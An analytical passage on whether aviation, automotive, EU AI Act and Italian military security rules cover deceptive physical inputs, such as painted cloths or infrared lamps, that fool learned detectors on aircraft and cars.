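The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers deceptive inputs whether or not a lens counts as an interface. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their security measures must cover "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

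| Element | Definition of IUEI (2018) | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| What must be unauthorized | The act | The person |
| What the attacker affects | Information or system interfaces | The system's use, outputs or performance |
| Medium | "Electronic", in the name of the threat | Any |
| Excluded attacks | Physical attacks and electromagnetic disturbance | None in the article |

Each difference makes it easier for the article to cover the runway pattern. The person who lays the cloth has no role in operating the aircraft and is plainly an unauthorised third party, so there is no need to decide whether anyone can authorise a view of a field. The camera's picture is accurate, but that doesn't matter because the article protects the output, and the reported runway position is false.

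The wording still may not cover a heated box that an air taxi's detector reports as an obstacle, because an object is in fact there. "Where appropriate" also leaves much to the provider's judgment. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, so a drafter should not copy the wording uncritically.

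The draft European standard *prEN 18282* could make the duty more concrete. According to iTeh Standards, it would provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately deals with a vulnerability, and it names adversarial examples. The draft was still at the enquiry stage in May 2026, and because it covers AI in general, it would need to be adapted to aircraft.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Under Article 108, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. This gives EASA a reason to address adversarial inputs, but manufacturers have no duty under Article 15 in the meantime. The Act also excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

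### Whether cars have the same gap

Car makers use two standards that together come closer to covering a deceived detector. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. A typical example is a camera that mistakes a pale lorry for bright sky.

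Under ISO 21448, engineers analyse such a hazard as a weakness in the system combined with a triggering condition, which is something in the scene that exposes the weakness. They search for these conditions, test the vehicle against them and try to reduce the number still undiscovered. This approach suits a learned detector better than a list of failed parts, because it starts from a system that works as built but still does something dangerous.

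ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, however. It covers a car missing a stop sign because the sign is faded, but a sticker computed to fool the car probably falls under ISO/SAE 21434. That standard has the manufacturer identify what needs protection, which could include the correct reading of road signs, along with the harm an attack could do, the possible attack paths and how feasible they are. The scope of ISO/SAE 21434 has no clause like the one that excludes physical attacks and jamming from IUEI.

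UN Regulation 155, which makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it, also supports including sensors. Its annex of threats lists interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. The entry appears among threats to connectivity, so it may have been written more for radio devices than for cameras.

Cars therefore have a smaller gap than aircraft. In the car standards, the safety process excludes deliberate attacks because the security process is supposed to handle them. In aviation, the safety assessment can exclude an attack that also falls outside the security definition. A car maker could still miss the sticker if its security team looked only at networks and its safety team only at weather and wear, but a regulator could correct that mistake in dividing the work without changing either standard's scope.

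### An Italian directive for military aircraft

Armed forces usually certify their own aircraft, and some have borrowed from the civil security documents. The Italian Ministry of Defence's 2020 directive combines DO-326A with general standards for evaluating computer security. It offers an alternative to the AMC 20-42 process and adds guidance on a system's performance under attack and its ability to complete a mission.

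The directive keeps the term IUEI and its exclusion of physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming. It cites ED-202A as the source of its definition, but its wording differs from EUROCAE's 2014 scope statement. It omits "electronic" before "information" and "logical" before "effects", as does the version in the preamble to the FAA's 2024 notice. The wording therefore gives an Italian official somewhat more support for including a deceptive scene in the definition than the reference to ED-202A suggests.

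The directive adds a second cyber threat, intentional electromagnetic interference. It defines this as the malicious generation of energy that introduces "noise or signals" into electronic systems, disrupting, confusing or damaging them. "Signals" and "confusing" suggest that the definition covers deception as well as disruption and damage. An infrared lamp that imitates a missile's exhaust would fit the definition fairly well, but a painted cloth would not, because it only reflects light.

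The rest of the definition is narrower, because the interference must be for "terrorist or criminal purposes". The phrase comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a civil standards body, and applies more clearly to a saboteur outside an airport than to an enemy soldier.

The assessment method is narrower still. The ministry treats the interference as a kind of high-intensity radiated field and suggests only an addition to the existing assessment for such fields. It says attacking a flying aircraft's software this way would take so much precision and power that it is more feasible in a laboratory. Manufacturers would test against new signals only if intelligence agencies or the contract specified them. Even then, a lamp far too weak to upset a circuit could still look like a missile to a detector.

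The directive also mentions an American option, a risk assessment process from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. The process links cyber risks to the standard analysis of how each part can fail and with what effect. British and American military rules may define the threat differently from the civil documents, so the argument that follows applies only where a force has kept the civil definition.

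### A missile warning sensor

A missile warning sensor detects the heat or ultraviolet light of an approaching missile. Its software has to distinguish a missile from a fire, a factory chimney or sunlight on water, and the aircraft may release flares automatically when the software reports a missile. Suppose an air force replaced this software with a learned detector and required the supplier to follow DO-326A, using the civil definition of IUEI.

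An opponent could make the detector report false launches or miss real ones. Lamps or small fires on the ground might imitate launches until the aircraft had used up its flares. A missile whose exhaust looked different from the training examples might go unreported. Neither method requires access to a data link, and trying to deceive sensors is an ordinary part of war.

The civil exclusion makes some sense because other authorities, such as police and communications regulators, deal with physical attacks and jamming, but those authorities have no power over an opposing army. If the air force copies the exclusion, it also adopts the assumption that someone else is handling the excluded attacks. Unless it names who is responsible for them, the supplier can meet every security requirement without considering the threat the sensor is meant to detect.

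The Italian directive shows how this could happen even under rules written for military aircraft. Its airworthiness section excludes physical attacks and jamming from IUEI, and assesses electromagnetic interference mainly by field strength. Its performance section applies to the security requirements the contract defines, so it would cover deceptive scenes only if the buyer asked for them. Its mission section excludes electromagnetic activities that make equipment malfunction. A system could therefore meet all three sections without anyone testing its detector against an infrared lamp.

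An air force could reasonably object that its electronic warfare specialists already do this work. They would normally test a warning sensor against flares, decoys and jammers, and they know much more about missiles than a cybersecurity team does. If they also test the learned detector, the exclusion does little harm, because the air force has another process for the excluded attacks, just as civil authorities do.

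But tests designed for conventional software might not be enough, because they typically use known decoys and realistic backgrounds. An opponent with a copy of the detector could compute a pattern of light that resembles neither. A stolen copy is a realistic assumption, since the most capable attacker in the Italian directive has close connections to the supply chain and access to information classified up to secret. Protecting the detector from theft is clearly cybersecurity work, but finding out what an opponent could do with a copy requires both teams, and each might expect the other to do it.

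Secrecy makes the division harder to manage. Under the directive's guideline, specific vulnerabilities and their possible effects are secret. A list of light patterns that fool the detector would presumably be secret too, and the electronic warfare testers might not be allowed to share it with the engineers who certify the aircraft.

It is also unclear whether a missed missile is an airworthiness problem. The Italian directive defines airworthiness as operation without significant hazard to the crew, people on the ground or other third parties. An aircraft that fails to detect a missile may still be safe to fly in peacetime, so its certifiers could leave the problem to those who assess combat performance. But a false alarm is clearly a safety hazard if a lamp makes a parked aircraft release flares, because the flares could injure the ground crew. Both groups therefore have to address the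 same weakness in the detector.

The air force can keep the civil definition if it assigns the excluded attacks to a named organisation. The Italian directive similarly assigns cyber testing to the air force's official test centre, the Reparto Sperimentale di Volo. For the warning sensor, the contract could give an electronic warfare test centre a copy of the trained detector and require the centre to assess deceptive scenes and report any safety hazards to the airworthiness authority.
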